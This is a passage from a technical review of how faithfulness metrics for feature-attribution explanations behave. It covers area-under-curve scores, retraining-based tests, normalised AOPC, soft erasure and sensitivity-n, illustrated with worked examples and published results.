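How much the choice of weights matters depends on whether the curves cross. If one explanation scores at least as well as another at every cutoff, its area score will be at least as high under any weights. If each scores higher at some cutoffs, either can have the higher area score, depending on the weights. An area score can therefore settle a comparison between crossing curves only if the evaluator has a reason for the weights.

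### The weights in published grids

Papers rarely state their weights, but the grid implies them. DeYoung and colleagues give each bin the same weight even though the bins are unevenly spaced. An evaluator who tested the same five levels, joined the points with straight lines and measured the actual area from 0 to 50% would use quite different weights:

| Share of tokens removed | Weight in the average over bins | Weight in the area from 0 to 50% |
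|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 5% |
| 5% | 20% | 9% |
| 10% | 20% | 15% |
| 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 50% | 20% | 30% |

The last column adds up to 99% because the starting point, where the evaluator has removed nothing, has the remaining 1% of the weight. Removals of up to a tenth of the text receive 60% of the weight in the average over bins but only 29% in the area. The average over bins suits an evaluator who cares mostly about the first few words an explanation lists, but neither set of weights is neutral.

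The weights also determine how much each position in the ranking counts. Suppose the features contribute independently, and the feature at rank $r$ of $n$ lowers the model's score by $e_r$. That feature is missing at every step from $r$ to $n$, so an equally weighted average over all cutoffs is

$$\sum_{r=1}^{n} \frac{n-r+1}{n}\, e_r$$

The top feature's effect counts in full, and the last feature's counts for $1/n$ of its size. With the bins that DeYoung and colleagues use, a token in the top 1% counts five times, a token ranked between 20 and 50% counts once, and tokens in the lower half of the ranking don't count.

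Scores with the same name can use different cutoffs. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) compute AUC-TP with an extra level at 5% and stop at 90%. They also omit the 1% bin from average comprehensiveness, which raises the weight of each remaining bin from 20% to 25%. In addition, they average over three replacements: deleting the token, blocking the model's attention to it and substituting a mask token. Their numbers may therefore not be comparable with those in the original papers.

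### What the average gains and hides

Averaging fixes some weaknesses of a single top-*k* test. It separates A and B, which tied at *k* = 3, and it penalises mistakes below the first cutoff. For example, ranking the useless token *d* second would lower A's average from 0.5375 to 0.425.

Curves with very different shapes can have the same area. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) discusses a photograph of an albatross with a deletion AUC of 0.27, and interprets this to mean that an evaluator must delete about 27% of the pixels before the classifier completely stops recognising the bird. That would be right if the probability stayed at 1 until 27% of the pixels were gone and then dropped to zero. But a straight line from 1 down to zero at 54% has the same area. So does a curve that drops to 0.27 at the first step and stays there, in which case the classifier never completely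 stops recognising the bird.

Averaging also hides crossings between curves. In the spam experiment by Barr and colleagues, three baselines led over different ranges of *k*, but an area score would have ranked only one of them first. Samek and colleagues avoided this problem by plotting AOPC for every number of steps. On one set of photographs, they describe gradient heatmaps as clearly better than a random order "at least initially", which a single number would not have shown. Evaluators must compute the curve to get its area, so they can publish both with little extra work.

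Most of the computation goes into running the model, because every step on every input needs a new run. With 5,040 images, 100 steps and ten repetitions, Samek and colleagues needed about five million runs to test one heatmap method on one dataset. They report that two configurations took roughly 36 hours on a 20-core workstation. Using five bins per text takes far fewer runs, but a coarse grid can skip the cutoff that decides the comparison, as the grid with only *k* = 1 and *k* = 4 did.

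Late steps require more computation but add little information. Every ranking ends with the same empty input, so the final step adds the same amount to each score. Just before that step, only a few features remain, and two rankings can differ only in which ones they leave. At the 90% level of AUC-TP, a long text is reduced to isolated words between masks. A difference in the model's output there may be weak evidence of how it handled the original text.

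### Inputs unlike the training data

A classifier learns from complete reviews or ordinary photographs. A review with half its words masked, or a photograph covered in black squares, lies outside its training distribution, the range of inputs it was trained on. The model still produces an output for such an input, but its training did little to make that output sensible.

The model's score can therefore fall either because the evaluator removed information the model was using or because the damaged input made the model behave erratically. A score that stays high can also be misleading. Atanasova and colleagues cite earlier work in which models stayed confident after losing most of their input tokens, even when the remaining few looked like nonsense to people.

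*Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) tested this objection on text classifiers. Masking tokens step by step produced internal representations outside the range seen in training, and the models then behaved unpredictably. Otherwise comparable classifiers received very different faithfulness scores. Part of such a difference may come from scale, which normalised versions of AOPC try to correct, but rescaling doesn't make the inputs more natural. Crothers and colleagues suggest calling the measured property "sensitivity to iterative masking". This name is accurate because the score describes how the model responds to masking, whether or not it shows what the model relied on.

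This problem can change how explanations rank against each other, because it affects some more than others. Following one explanation may mean removing a single large patch, while following another means removing the same number of scattered pixels. A network may react differently to those patterns for reasons unrelated to the pixels' importance. Zheng and colleagues report that completely random explanations sometimes received better scores on ordinary removal tests than explanations that matched the known answer.

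### Stopping early, retraining and better replacements

The simplest response is to stop perturbing the input before it becomes too unnatural, as Samek and colleagues did at 15.7% and DeYoung and colleagues at 50%. This takes little compute and keeps the original model, but the stopping point is itself a cutoff. It also helps less with sufficiency, where the smallest bins produce the most unnatural inputs. In a 300-word review, keeping only the top 1% leaves three words, while removing the top 1% leaves 297.

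Another response is to train a new model on damaged inputs. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this approach as ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The evaluator computes an attribution for every training and test input, removes the same share of top-ranked features from each, trains a new network on the damaged training set, and measures its accuracy on the damaged test set. A large drop in accuracy suggests that the removed features carried information the network needed. Because the new network was trained on damaged inputs, their unfamiliarity no longer explains the drop.

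A small drop is harder to interpret. The features may have been unimportant, or other features may have carried the same information. In the four-token example, a retrained model could compensate for the loss of *b* by using *c*. More fundamentally, ROAR tests a retrained network instead of the one that produced the original output, so it measures how much the removed features help a network learn the task, not whether the original model relied on them, which is what faithfulness concerns.

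Retraining also takes a lot of compute. ROAR's original procedure trains five networks for each method and removal level. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels, with three networks trained for each combination, or 120 in all. That was too many for ImageNet, so the experiment used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images.

Results on CIFAR-10 suggest that smoother maps can also score better under ROAR. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that for three methods, including integrated gradients, accuracy didn't drop until 70% of the pixels were removed. The paper's own method did much better, but slightly worse than two others that produce smoother maps. After smoothing, it performed about as well as they did. One plausible reason is that a retrained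 network can reconstruct scattered missing pixels from their neighbours but can't reconstruct a large missing region. If so, the score depends partly on how the removed pixels are arranged, not only on how much the original model used them.

The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. If an explanation highlights the outline of a bird and the evaluator blacks out that region, the retrained network can learn to recognise birds from bird-shaped holes. Accuracy then stays high, so a good explanation gets a poor score. Zheng and colleagues call this information leakage and credit the finding to the researchers who developed an alternative called ROAD ("remove and debias").

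ROAD keeps the original model and fills each removed pixel with a linear estimate from its neighbours plus some noise, which makes the removal harder to detect. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) tested whether retraining still mattered with this replacement. Across eight attribution methods, the rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least relevant were removed first, where 1 means identical order. This is good evidence that evaluators can skip retraining when they use this replacement, but weaker evidence that the shared ranking is right, since both procedures could be wrong. The method also depends on neighbouring pixels resembling one another, and neighbouring words usually don't predict a missing word in the same simple way.

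### Fine-tuning with random masks

F-Fidelity, by Zheng and colleagues, fine-tunes a copy of the original model only once, on inputs from which random masks have removed up to a fraction β of the elements, such as pixels or tokens. The masks don't depend on any explanation, so their shapes can't leak information the way mask shapes do in ROAR. The evaluator can then use the same fine-tuned model to test every explanation method.

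The second part of the method keeps the test inputs similar to those the model saw during fine-tuning. Suppose an explanation selects *s* of the input's *N* elements. Instead of removing all of them, the evaluator removes a random sample, whose size is

$$\min(\alpha s,\; \beta N)$$

Here α is the share of the selected elements to remove, and βN is the largest number of elements removed during fine-tuning. With 1,000 elements, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the evaluator removes 50 elements if an explanation selects 100. If it selects 400, α alone would give 200, but the cap limits the number to 100. The evaluator chooses which selected elements to remove at random and measures how much accuracy falls. If the explanation is faithful, accuracy should fall a lot in this test and only a little in a companion test that samples from the elements the explanation didn't select.

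The evaluator must still set α and β, and the score depends on *s*. Zheng and colleagues therefore repeat the test for explanations that cover 5 to 95% of the input, in steps of five percentage points, and take the area under the resulting curve. The cap makes large values of *s* less damaging, but the area is still a weighted average over cutoffs. The score also depends on whether predictions are correct, so, like AUC-TP, it keeps a verdict cutoff.

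Zheng and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, the cap also means the curve can be used to find how many elements belong to the most influential group. The score rises as *s* grows towards the size of that group. Once *s* exceeds that size and the cap takes effect, the evaluator removes the same number of elements from a pool with more and more weak ones, so the score falls. The peak therefore indicates a natural size for the explanation. The proof assumes that the explanation ranks elements correctly and that elements fall into distinct groups whose members have equal influence, so it is less helpful when the quality of the ranking is in doubt.

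In Zheng and colleagues' tests, F-Fidelity usually recovered the known order of deliberately degraded explanations better than ROAR did. But the objection that the evaluator is testing a different model still partly applies. Random masking during fine-tuning rewards the model for using other evidence when the evidence it usually relies on is missing. A classifier that originally depended on "superb" may learn to use "brilliant" as well, and removing "superb" will then have less effect than it had on the original model.

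## Putting area scores on a common scale

An area score of 0.5 can be excellent for one model and poor for another, because the best and worst achievable areas depend on the model. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with four tiny models. Each takes four binary features and outputs 1.0 when all four are present. Removing a feature sets it to 0. The table gives the lowest and highest areas across all possible removal orders.

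| Model | Output | Lowest area | Highest area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | $0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 3 | $0.7\,(x_1 \text{ or } x_2) + 0.3\,(x_3 \text{ or } x_4)$ | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| 4 | $0.7\,(x_1 \text{ and } x_2) + 0.3\,(x_3 \text{ and } x_4)$ | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The best possible area for model 3 is 0.60, but even the worst ranking for model 4 scores 0.65. This is because model 3 needs only one feature from each pair, so the first removal never changes its output, while model 4 needs both, so the first removal always lowers the output.

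Models 1 and 2 are weighted sums of their features, so the correct attribution for each feature is its weight. This attribution scores 0.75 for model 1 and 0.90 for model 2. An evaluator who compared those scores would conclude that model 2 had the more faithful explanation, although both explanations are correct. Model 2 scores higher only because it relies mostly on one feature.

### Rescaling by the best and worst possible areas

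Normalized AOPC, or NAOPC, places each area between the limits for the same model and input:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - L}{U - L}$$

Here $L$ is the lowest area that any ordering of the features produces and $U$ is the highest. (The paper's printed equation subtracts $U$ in the numerator, which would give scores from −1 to 0, but its algorithm subtracts $L$, as here.) The correct attributions for models 1 and 2 now both score 1.

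In the four-token example, there are 24 possible orderings. The worst of them remove the useless token *d* first and split up *b* and *c*, as in *d*, *b*, *a*, *c*, which gives an area of 0.30. The best is *b*, *c*, *a*, *d*, at 0.575, which is attribution B's own order. Therefore

$$\text{A: } \frac{0.5375-0.30}{0.575-0.30} \approx 0.86 \qquad \text{B: } \frac{0.575-0.30}{0.575-0.30} = 1$$

Edin and colleagues use the same limits for sufficiency. They compute it by removing the lowest-ranked features first, so a good explanation should have an area close to $L$. A's area is then 0.375 and B's is 0.3625. After rescaling, these are about 0.27 and 0.23.

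B's score of 1 means that no other order does better on comprehensiveness, but it doesn't show that B describes the model correctly. The order *c*, *a*, *b*, *d* achieves the best possible sufficiency but only 0.68 on normalised comprehensiveness, and no order is best on both. The search for $U$ also produces a ranking, which scores 1 by construction. Earlier critics cited by Edin and colleagues argued on similar grounds that these metrics are themselves attribution methods, so a high score may show only that an explanation resembles the ranking that the metric scores highest.

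### Searching for the limits

The exact version of NAOPC tries every ordering of the features. $N$ features have $N!$ orderings, or about 479 million for 12 features, and Edin and colleagues used the exact version only on texts of up to 12 features. An evaluator could run the model fewer times by storing its output for each subset of features, because the output depends on which features are missing and not on the order in which they were removed. Twelve features have 4,096 subsets, and their stored outputs are enough to calculate the area for every ordering. But the number of subsets doubles with each extra feature, so exact search is still infeasible for ordinary reviews.

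For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds orderings one feature at a time. To find $U$, the evaluator extends each partial ordering by every remaining feature in turn, runs the model, and adds the new fall in the model's score to the total so far. The evaluator then keeps the *B* partial orderings with the highest totals, where *B* is the beam size, and repeats the process. A second search keeps the lowest totals to find $L$. The two searches together need about $BN^2$ model runs.

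Beam search can miss the true limit when features interact. In the four-token example, a search with a beam size of 1 keeps *a* after the first step, because removing *a* alone causes the largest fall. It never tries removing *b* and *c* first, and it ends with the order *a*, *c*, *b*, *d*, which has an area of 0.55. Using 0.55 as the upper limit gives A a score of 0.95 and B a score of 1.10, which is above the supposed maximum. With a beam size of 2, the search also keeps *b* after the first step and finds the correct limit. Every area the search returns comes from a real ordering, so the estimated range can be too narrow but never too wide.

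To choose *B*, Edin and colleagues start at 1 and keep doubling until the limits change by less than a set amount twice in a row. That amount is another cutoff, and stable limits can still be wrong. On short texts, a beam size of 5 gave nearly the same rankings as exact search. It also gave stable limits on four of the five sets of longer texts, but AG-News, a dataset of news articles sorted by topic, needed a beam size of 1,000. Edin and colleagues suspect that the AG-News models' output changes only when several words are removed together, as with *b* and *c*, but they did not test this.

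An ordinary area score for a 100-token text needs 100 model runs, while normalising it with a beam size of 5 needs about 50,000. For BERT, a text model with 110 million parameters, normalisation took around one minute on a data-centre graphics processor, and about ten minutes for a 512-token text. If the time grows in proportion to model size, as Edin and colleagues expect, a model with 7 billion parameters would need about an hour for the 100-token text. An evaluator can reuse the limits to test any number of attribution methods on the same model and inputs.

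### Rankings before and after normalisation

Edin and colleagues tested twelve public models built on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Each had been trained on one of five datasets: Yelp, IMDB, SST-2, AG-News and SNLI. The first three contain reviews labelled as positive or negative, and SNLI contains sentence pairs like those in e-SNLI. They implemented eight attribution methods and removed tokens by replacing them with a mask token.

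They first computed exact limits on 339 short Yelp reviews with a median length of five words. The upper limit was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A raw area of 0.25 would therefore be close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model. The evaluation toolkit ferret, however, lists the same range for this score for every model, from −1 to 1, with 1 as the best value.

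On longer texts, they used Kendall's correlation to compare rankings by raw area with rankings by normalised area. A value of 1 means the order stayed the same, and 0 means half of all pairs swapped places.

| Dataset | Ranking of models, comprehensiveness | Ranking of models, sufficiency | Ranking of methods, comprehensiveness | Ranking of methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
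| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalisation usually changed the order of models more than the order of methods. Edin and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent across all datasets, but on SNLI the order of models by sufficiency didn't change at all. On the three review datasets, fewer than 7% of model pairs swapped places on comprehensiveness, while 14 to 29% did on sufficiency. The lowest correlation between model orders before and after normalisation, 0.25 on AG-News, is based on only three models, so a single swap lowers the correlation for one method from 1 to 0.33.

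The effect was larger on short texts, and Edin and colleagues suggest this is because long texts contain many words the model ignores. Suppose a model relies on two words, each worth half of its score. The area is smallest when an evaluator removes those two words first and largest when the evaluator removes them last. The possible areas run from 0.375 to 0.875 in a four-word text and from 0.015 to 0.995 in a 100-word text. In long texts, models that rely on different numbers of words therefore have similar limits, so rescaling changes their areas less.

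For a single model and input, normalisation cannot change the order of methods at all. It subtracts the same number from every method's area and divides by the same positive number, and Shanklin and colleagues use exactly this condition to decide when two versions of a metric rank explanations identically. Averages over a dataset can still change order, because each input has its own range. In this invented case, method P has the higher raw average and method Q the higher normalised average:

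| | Possible range | Raw area of P | Raw area of Q | Normalised P | Normalised Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Input 2 | 0.25 to 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Average | | 0.39 | 0.375 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Normalising gives more weight to inputs with a narrow range, which explains how the correlations for methods can fall below 1. Edin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that normalisation is unnecessary for ranking methods on one model, but they recommend it in every other case, including comparisons between models that differ only in their random training seed. Skipping normalisation when ranking methods on one model is reasonable if the gaps between methods are large.

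Edin and colleagues identified eleven published studies that compare raw areas across models, including several that propose training methods meant to make models easier to explain. They did not rerun those studies, so their results cast doubt on the conclusions but don't show that any particular one is wrong. They also suspect that other metrics have the same problem. For example, if a metric counts how many features an evaluator must remove to flip the answer, a model that relies on fewer features will tend to score better.

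### Choices that rescaling leaves in place

Normalisation does not change the grid of cutoffs, so A still scores higher than B on the grid with only *k* = 1 and *k* = 4. Possible areas on that grid range from 0.375 to 0.525, which gives A a normalised score of 1 and B a score of 0.33.

Normalised scores also still depend on what replaces the removed tokens. GPT-2 has no mask token, so Edin and colleagues used its end-of-text marker instead. Every attribution method then received a similar score, even after normalisation. They suggest that placing these markers mid-sentence quickly takes the input outside the training distribution. This can distort the limits too, because the search for the upper limit $U$ selects whichever removals lower the model's score fastest, including those that do so only by making the input unfamiliar. A low normalised score may therefore result from an inflated $U$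 rather than a bad explanation.

This possibility complicates one of the paper's main findings. On the longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method was DecompX, which traces each token's contribution through all of a model's layers. Its normalised comprehensiveness was 0.75 for the BERT model trained on IMDB and 0.44 for the RoBERTa model trained on the same data. Edin and colleagues suggest that the RoBERTa model violates assumptions shared by most attribution methods, such as that features contribute independently. An upper limit that depends on odd masked inputs would produce the same gap, and their experiments cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

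Area scores also depend on the unit used for the model's output. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) scores the same attributions in probabilities and in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). One method's comprehensiveness on e-SNLI was 0.664 in probabilities and 4.927 in log-odds. Rescaling both to a range from 0 to 1 doesn't make them equivalent, because log-odds stretch differences between probabilities near 0 and 1. In the four-token example, A's normalised score is 0.86 in probabilities and 0.89 in log-odds. Sun uses a third unit, log-probabilities, which can fall without limit.

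### Whether the range is a real difference between models

Dividing by a model's own range removes information that a reader may want. Model 2 relies mainly on one feature, while model 1 spreads its reliance over four, so a short explanation of model 2 leaves out less. Edin and colleagues accept that relying on few features may be desirable, but argue that evaluators should measure this separately, using entropy. Entropy is higher when importance is spread more evenly. The entropy of the correct attributions is about 1.85 bits for model 1 and 1.16 bits for model 2, out of a possible 2.

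Their position follows from the definition of faithfulness. If two explanations are correct, a faithfulness score shouldn't favour one because its model is simpler. But model simplicity matters to a lender who must give applicants two reasons for a refusal. Two reasons can account for 90% of model 2's output but only 70% of model 1's, and normalisation would hide this difference.

A very narrow range is also a problem. If the best and worst areas for an input are 0.40 and 0.42, the order of the features barely affects the area, yet normalisation stretches the difference to the full range from 0 to 1. If the limits are equal, the score is undefined. Publishing the raw area and both limits alongside the normalised score would let readers recognise such cases, and would require no extra computation once the search is done.

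Researchers still use raw scores to compare models. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, a 2026 study that shares two authors with *Normalized AOPC*, removed attention layers, which pass information between tokens, from five language models and compared the raw scores before and after. With 12 layers removed, Mistral 7B's accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 0.836 to 0.772. The comprehensiveness of its LIME explanations fell from 0.344 to 0.195, while their sufficiency, for which lower is better, improved slightly from 0.145 to 0.140. The study concludes that removing layers can make explanations less faithful, but acknowledges that lower confidence in the model's answers tends to reduce both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Lower confidence could therefore account for at least part of the fall in comprehensiveness, and the raw scores can't show how much.

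Normalising would help separate these effects, but it would require separate limits for every text at every stage of layer removal, and each model was tested at up to 17 stages. The study already used more than 6,000 GPU hours on samples of 200 texts per dataset.

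## Scores that use attribution values instead of a selected set

Area scores, raw or normalised, depend only on the order of the features. Soft erasure uses the attribution values themselves, and so do tests that compare those values with observed changes in the model's output.

### Soft erasure

A language model represents each token as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, set some of those numbers to zero at random instead of deleting the whole token. If token $i$ has the vector $\mathbf{x}_i$ and the attribution $a_i$, its masked vector is

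$$\mathbf{x}'_i = \mathbf{x}_i \odot \mathbf{e}_i, \qquad \mathbf{e}_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_i$ is a random list of zeros and ones, $\odot$ means multiplying position by position, and $q_i$ is the probability of keeping each number. The evaluator sets $q_i = a_i$ to test sufficiency, so important tokens stay mostly intact, and $q_i = 1 - a_i$ to test comprehensiveness, so important tokens lose the most. If a token has an attribution of 0.2 and a vector of 1,000 numbers, the sufficiency test keeps about 200 of them and the comprehensiveness test keeps about 800.

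The evaluator masks every token in this way and runs the model on the result. Let $D(X')$ be the fall in the probability of the original answer when the model receives the masked input $X'$, counting any rise as zero. Let $D_0$ be the fall when every vector is zero. The formulas that Zhao and Aletras give then simplify to

$$\text{Soft-NC} = \frac{D(X'_{\text{remove}})}{D_0} \qquad\qquad \text{Soft-NS} = 1 - \frac{D(X'_{\text{keep}})}{D_0}$$

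where NC stands for normalised comprehensiveness and NS for normalised sufficiency. Higher is better for both, unlike with ordinary sufficiency.

Dividing by $D_0$ takes only one extra model run per input, but it corrects for less than Edin and colleagues' search for the best and worst orderings. One of their four tiny models requires either feature from each pair, and another requires both. Both models' outputs fall from 1 to 0 when all the features are removed, so $D_0$ is the same for both, even though their possible area scores are very different.

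Zhao and Aletras object to fixing the length of a rationale in advance because this ignores part of the input. In their tests the ordinary scores generally rose with length, so they did not help in choosing one. They recommend finding the most faithful attribution and then choosing between a top-*k* list and a heat map on practical grounds. They also report that real attributions score better than random ones more often with soft scores than with ordinary scores averaged over five lengths.

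Soft erasure may also disrupt the model less than removing whole tokens, because partly masking a vector is a form of dropout, a training technique that zeroes random numbers inside a network. But in the sufficiency test, a token with an attribution near zero loses almost its entire vector. If an attribution puts nearly all its weight on a few words of a long review, the model still receives a nearly blank text.

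Soft erasure also requires attributions between 0 and 1, since the evaluator uses them as probabilities. Many methods produce negative or much larger numbers, so the evaluator has to convert them first, which can change the score considerably.

### Attributions on different scales

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) point out that the sum of the attributions determines how much text the sufficiency test keeps. In the four-token example, the values of attribution A are 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0. They add up to 1, so the test keeps one token's worth of input on average. Doubling the values to 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 and 0 preserves their order and proportions but raises the sum to 2, so the test keeps twice as much.

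The table of removals for that example is enough to calculate the effect on the scores if the evaluator keeps or zeroes each token's vector as a whole. Huang and Chan's formula does this by drawing one random zero or one per token, whereas Zhao and Aletras draw a separate zero or one for every number in the vector. Doubling A raises its Soft-NS from 0.33 to 0.73 and its Soft-NC from 0.28 to 0.59.

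Huang and Chan found a similar pattern on IMDb film reviews with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters:

| Attribution | Expected number of words kept | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random numbers | 80 | 0.132 |

Value Zeroing measures the effect of zeroing a token's representation, and DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention for each word the model generates. Random numbers scored higher than every method except Grad-ELLM. This result is hard to explain unless the amount of retained text affects the score.

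Huang and Chan apply their objection to both scores, but the evidence is weaker for comprehensiveness. On this dataset, removing more words did not reliably raise Soft-NC. Random numbers removed about 80 words and scored 0.005, while DeepLIFT removed about 20 and scored 0.006.

Their remedy is to make every attribution keep the same expected share of the input, π. The evaluator raises each value $s_i$ to a power α, chosen so that the average over all $m$ tokens equals π:

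$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\,\alpha} = \pi$$

A power below 1 raises values between 0 and 1, and a power above 1 lowers them. The evaluator then computes the soft scores, called π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, from the transformed values. In the comprehensiveness test, π is the expected share that the evaluator removes.

Huang and Chan also measure the effect on the output differently, because their models generate text. They compare the probabilities of all possible next tokens before and after masking, using the Hellinger distance:

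$$H(P, P') = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\Big[\sum_{i}\big(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{p'_i}\,\big)^2\Big]^{1/2}$$

This distance is 0 when the two probability distributions are identical and 1 when no token has a nonzero probability in both. As before, the evaluator divides by the distance for an all-zero input.

Raising A's values to the power α, with α at roughly 0.35, gives about 0.78, 0.65, 0.57 and 0, which keeps half the tokens on average. The doubled values already keep half, so they are unchanged. Measured by the fall in probability, as before, Soft-NS is now 0.74 for A and 0.73 for the doubled version, and Soft-NC is 0.61 and 0.59. Most of the gap is gone, but some remains because raising the values to a power changes the proportions between them, so the original scale still has some influence.

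Attributions with many exact zeros also can't reach a high π unless the evaluator adjusts them first. For example, token *d* has an attribution of 0, which stays 0 when raised to any positive power, so no power can make the four tokens average 0.75 or more.

### Whether the retained share is another cutoff

The retained share π plays much the same role as a rule to keep the top 20% of tokens. Both fix how much of the input the test keeps, although with π the evaluator doesn't form a set and the attribution values still matter. In the four-token example, the choice of π decides the winner:

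| π | Expected number of tokens | Soft-NC of A | Soft-NC of B | Soft-NS of A | Soft-NS of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

A does better on comprehensiveness at π = 0.25, and B does better at π = 0.50. On sufficiency, B does better at π = 0.25 and A at π = 0.50. The rankings under ordinary comprehensiveness and sufficiency reversed in the same way between *k* = 1 and *k* = 2. The margins are smaller here because random masking mixes many different removals, so an attribution gets partial credit for sets it doesn't rank first.

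Huang and Chan test 19 values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, average over 15 random masks at each, and report the area under the curve. This again averages across levels, as area scores do, and raises the same question of how much weight each level should have.

On the SST-2 reviews, most methods beat random numbers on sufficiency only when π was between about 0.5 and 0.65, and some beat them on comprehensiveness from about 0.6 upwards. An evaluator who tested only π = 0.2 might have concluded that the methods were no better than chance. Huang and Chan say it is unclear whether the models need more context to do the task or the attributions put the top words in the wrong order.

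Over the whole range, controlling π corrected the most obvious error in sufficiency. Random numbers fell from second place on IMDb to last, on both the Llama model and a Mistral model of similar size. Value Zeroing rose from last place to near the top. Comprehensiveness separated the methods from chance less well. Random numbers scored higher on average than three of the eight methods for one model, and had the highest score on SST-2 for the other.

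Huang and Chan report that Grad-ELLM had the best average π-Soft-NC on both models. On one model, its lead over DeepLIFT (0.919 to 0.887) depends on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. BoolQ scores reached 2.4 because the masked inputs changed the output more than an all-zero input did. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM would rank fourth. Huang and Chan also used the same metrics to choose how many network layers Grad-ELLM uses for each dataset and model, an advantage the other methods did not have. In a second version of the test, which kept the model's attention weights as they were for the original input, Grad-ELLM fell from first to seventh in average score on one model.

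### Predicting the change in the output

Attributions can also serve as predictions. If *a* has an attribution of 0.5 and *b* has 0.3, one might expect the output to fall by 0.8 when an evaluator removes both. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, turned this expectation into a property called sensitivity-*n*. An attribution φ satisfies it if, for every set $S$ of exactly *n* features,

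$$\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{S \to 0})$$

where $f$ is the model's output and $x_{S \to 0}$ is the input with the features in $S$ set to zero. When *n* is the total number of features, this means that the attributions must add up to the difference between the full input and an empty one.

In the four-token example, the list of individual falls (0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0) satisfies sensitivity-1, but no list of four numbers satisfies sensitivity-2. The tokens can be split into two pairs in three ways, and sensitivity-2 requires the falls for the two pairs in each split to add up to the sum of all four attributions. The three totals must therefore be equal, but they are 0.40 for *ab* and *cd*, 0.50 for *ac* and *bd*, and 1.00 for *ad* and *bc*.

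Ancona and colleagues prove that five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, satisfy sensitivity-*n* at every *n* only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. One number per feature can't describe how features interact. These methods would therefore fail a yes-or-no test of the property for almost any neural network, so Ancona and colleagues measure how close each method comes to satisfying it.

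For each input and each *n*, they draw 100 random sets of *n* features and calculate the correlation between the summed attributions and the actual changes in output. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, use the same idea at a fixed set size as their definition of faithfulness, which researchers often call faithfulness correlation:

$$\mu_F = \underset{S:\,|S| = n}{\text{corr}}\left(\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i,\;\; f(x) - f(x_{S \to \bar{x}})\right)$$

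The replacement values come from a reference input $\bar{x}$, such as all zeros or the average of the training data. A correlation of 1 means that the change in output increases linearly with the summed attributions.

Every set of *n* features can enter this calculation, not only the top-ranked one, so the evaluator doesn't need a selection cutoff. But the evaluator must still choose *n*, and that choice can decide the result. For attributions A and B, using every possible set of each size, the correlations are:

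| Set size *n* | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.82 |

At *n* = 1, A does much better because its order matches the falls caused by removing tokens one at a time. At *n* = 2, the largest fall comes from removing *b* and *c* together. B predicts the largest change for that pair, while A predicts larger changes for two other pairs. At *n* = 3, each set contains all but one token, and A's predictions are almost useless. At *n* = 4, only one set exists, so no correlation can be calculated.

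Averaged over the three sizes, A scores 0.53 and B scores 0.55. These averages are almost equal, even though A and B differ greatly at *n* = 1 and *n* = 3.

Set size also mattered in real models. Ancona and colleagues tested Occlusion-1, which sets each feature to zero in turn and takes the change in output as that feature's attribution. It satisfies sensitivity-1 by construction, but its correlation fell steadily as *n* grew in every experiment. They recommend integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and a related method for capturing the joint effects of many features. On one image of a handwritten zero, removing the top pixels chosen by Occlusion-1 changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, removing those chosen by integrated gradients had more effect. The methods agreed at almost every *n* on a very simple network for film reviews, where each word contributed nearly independently.

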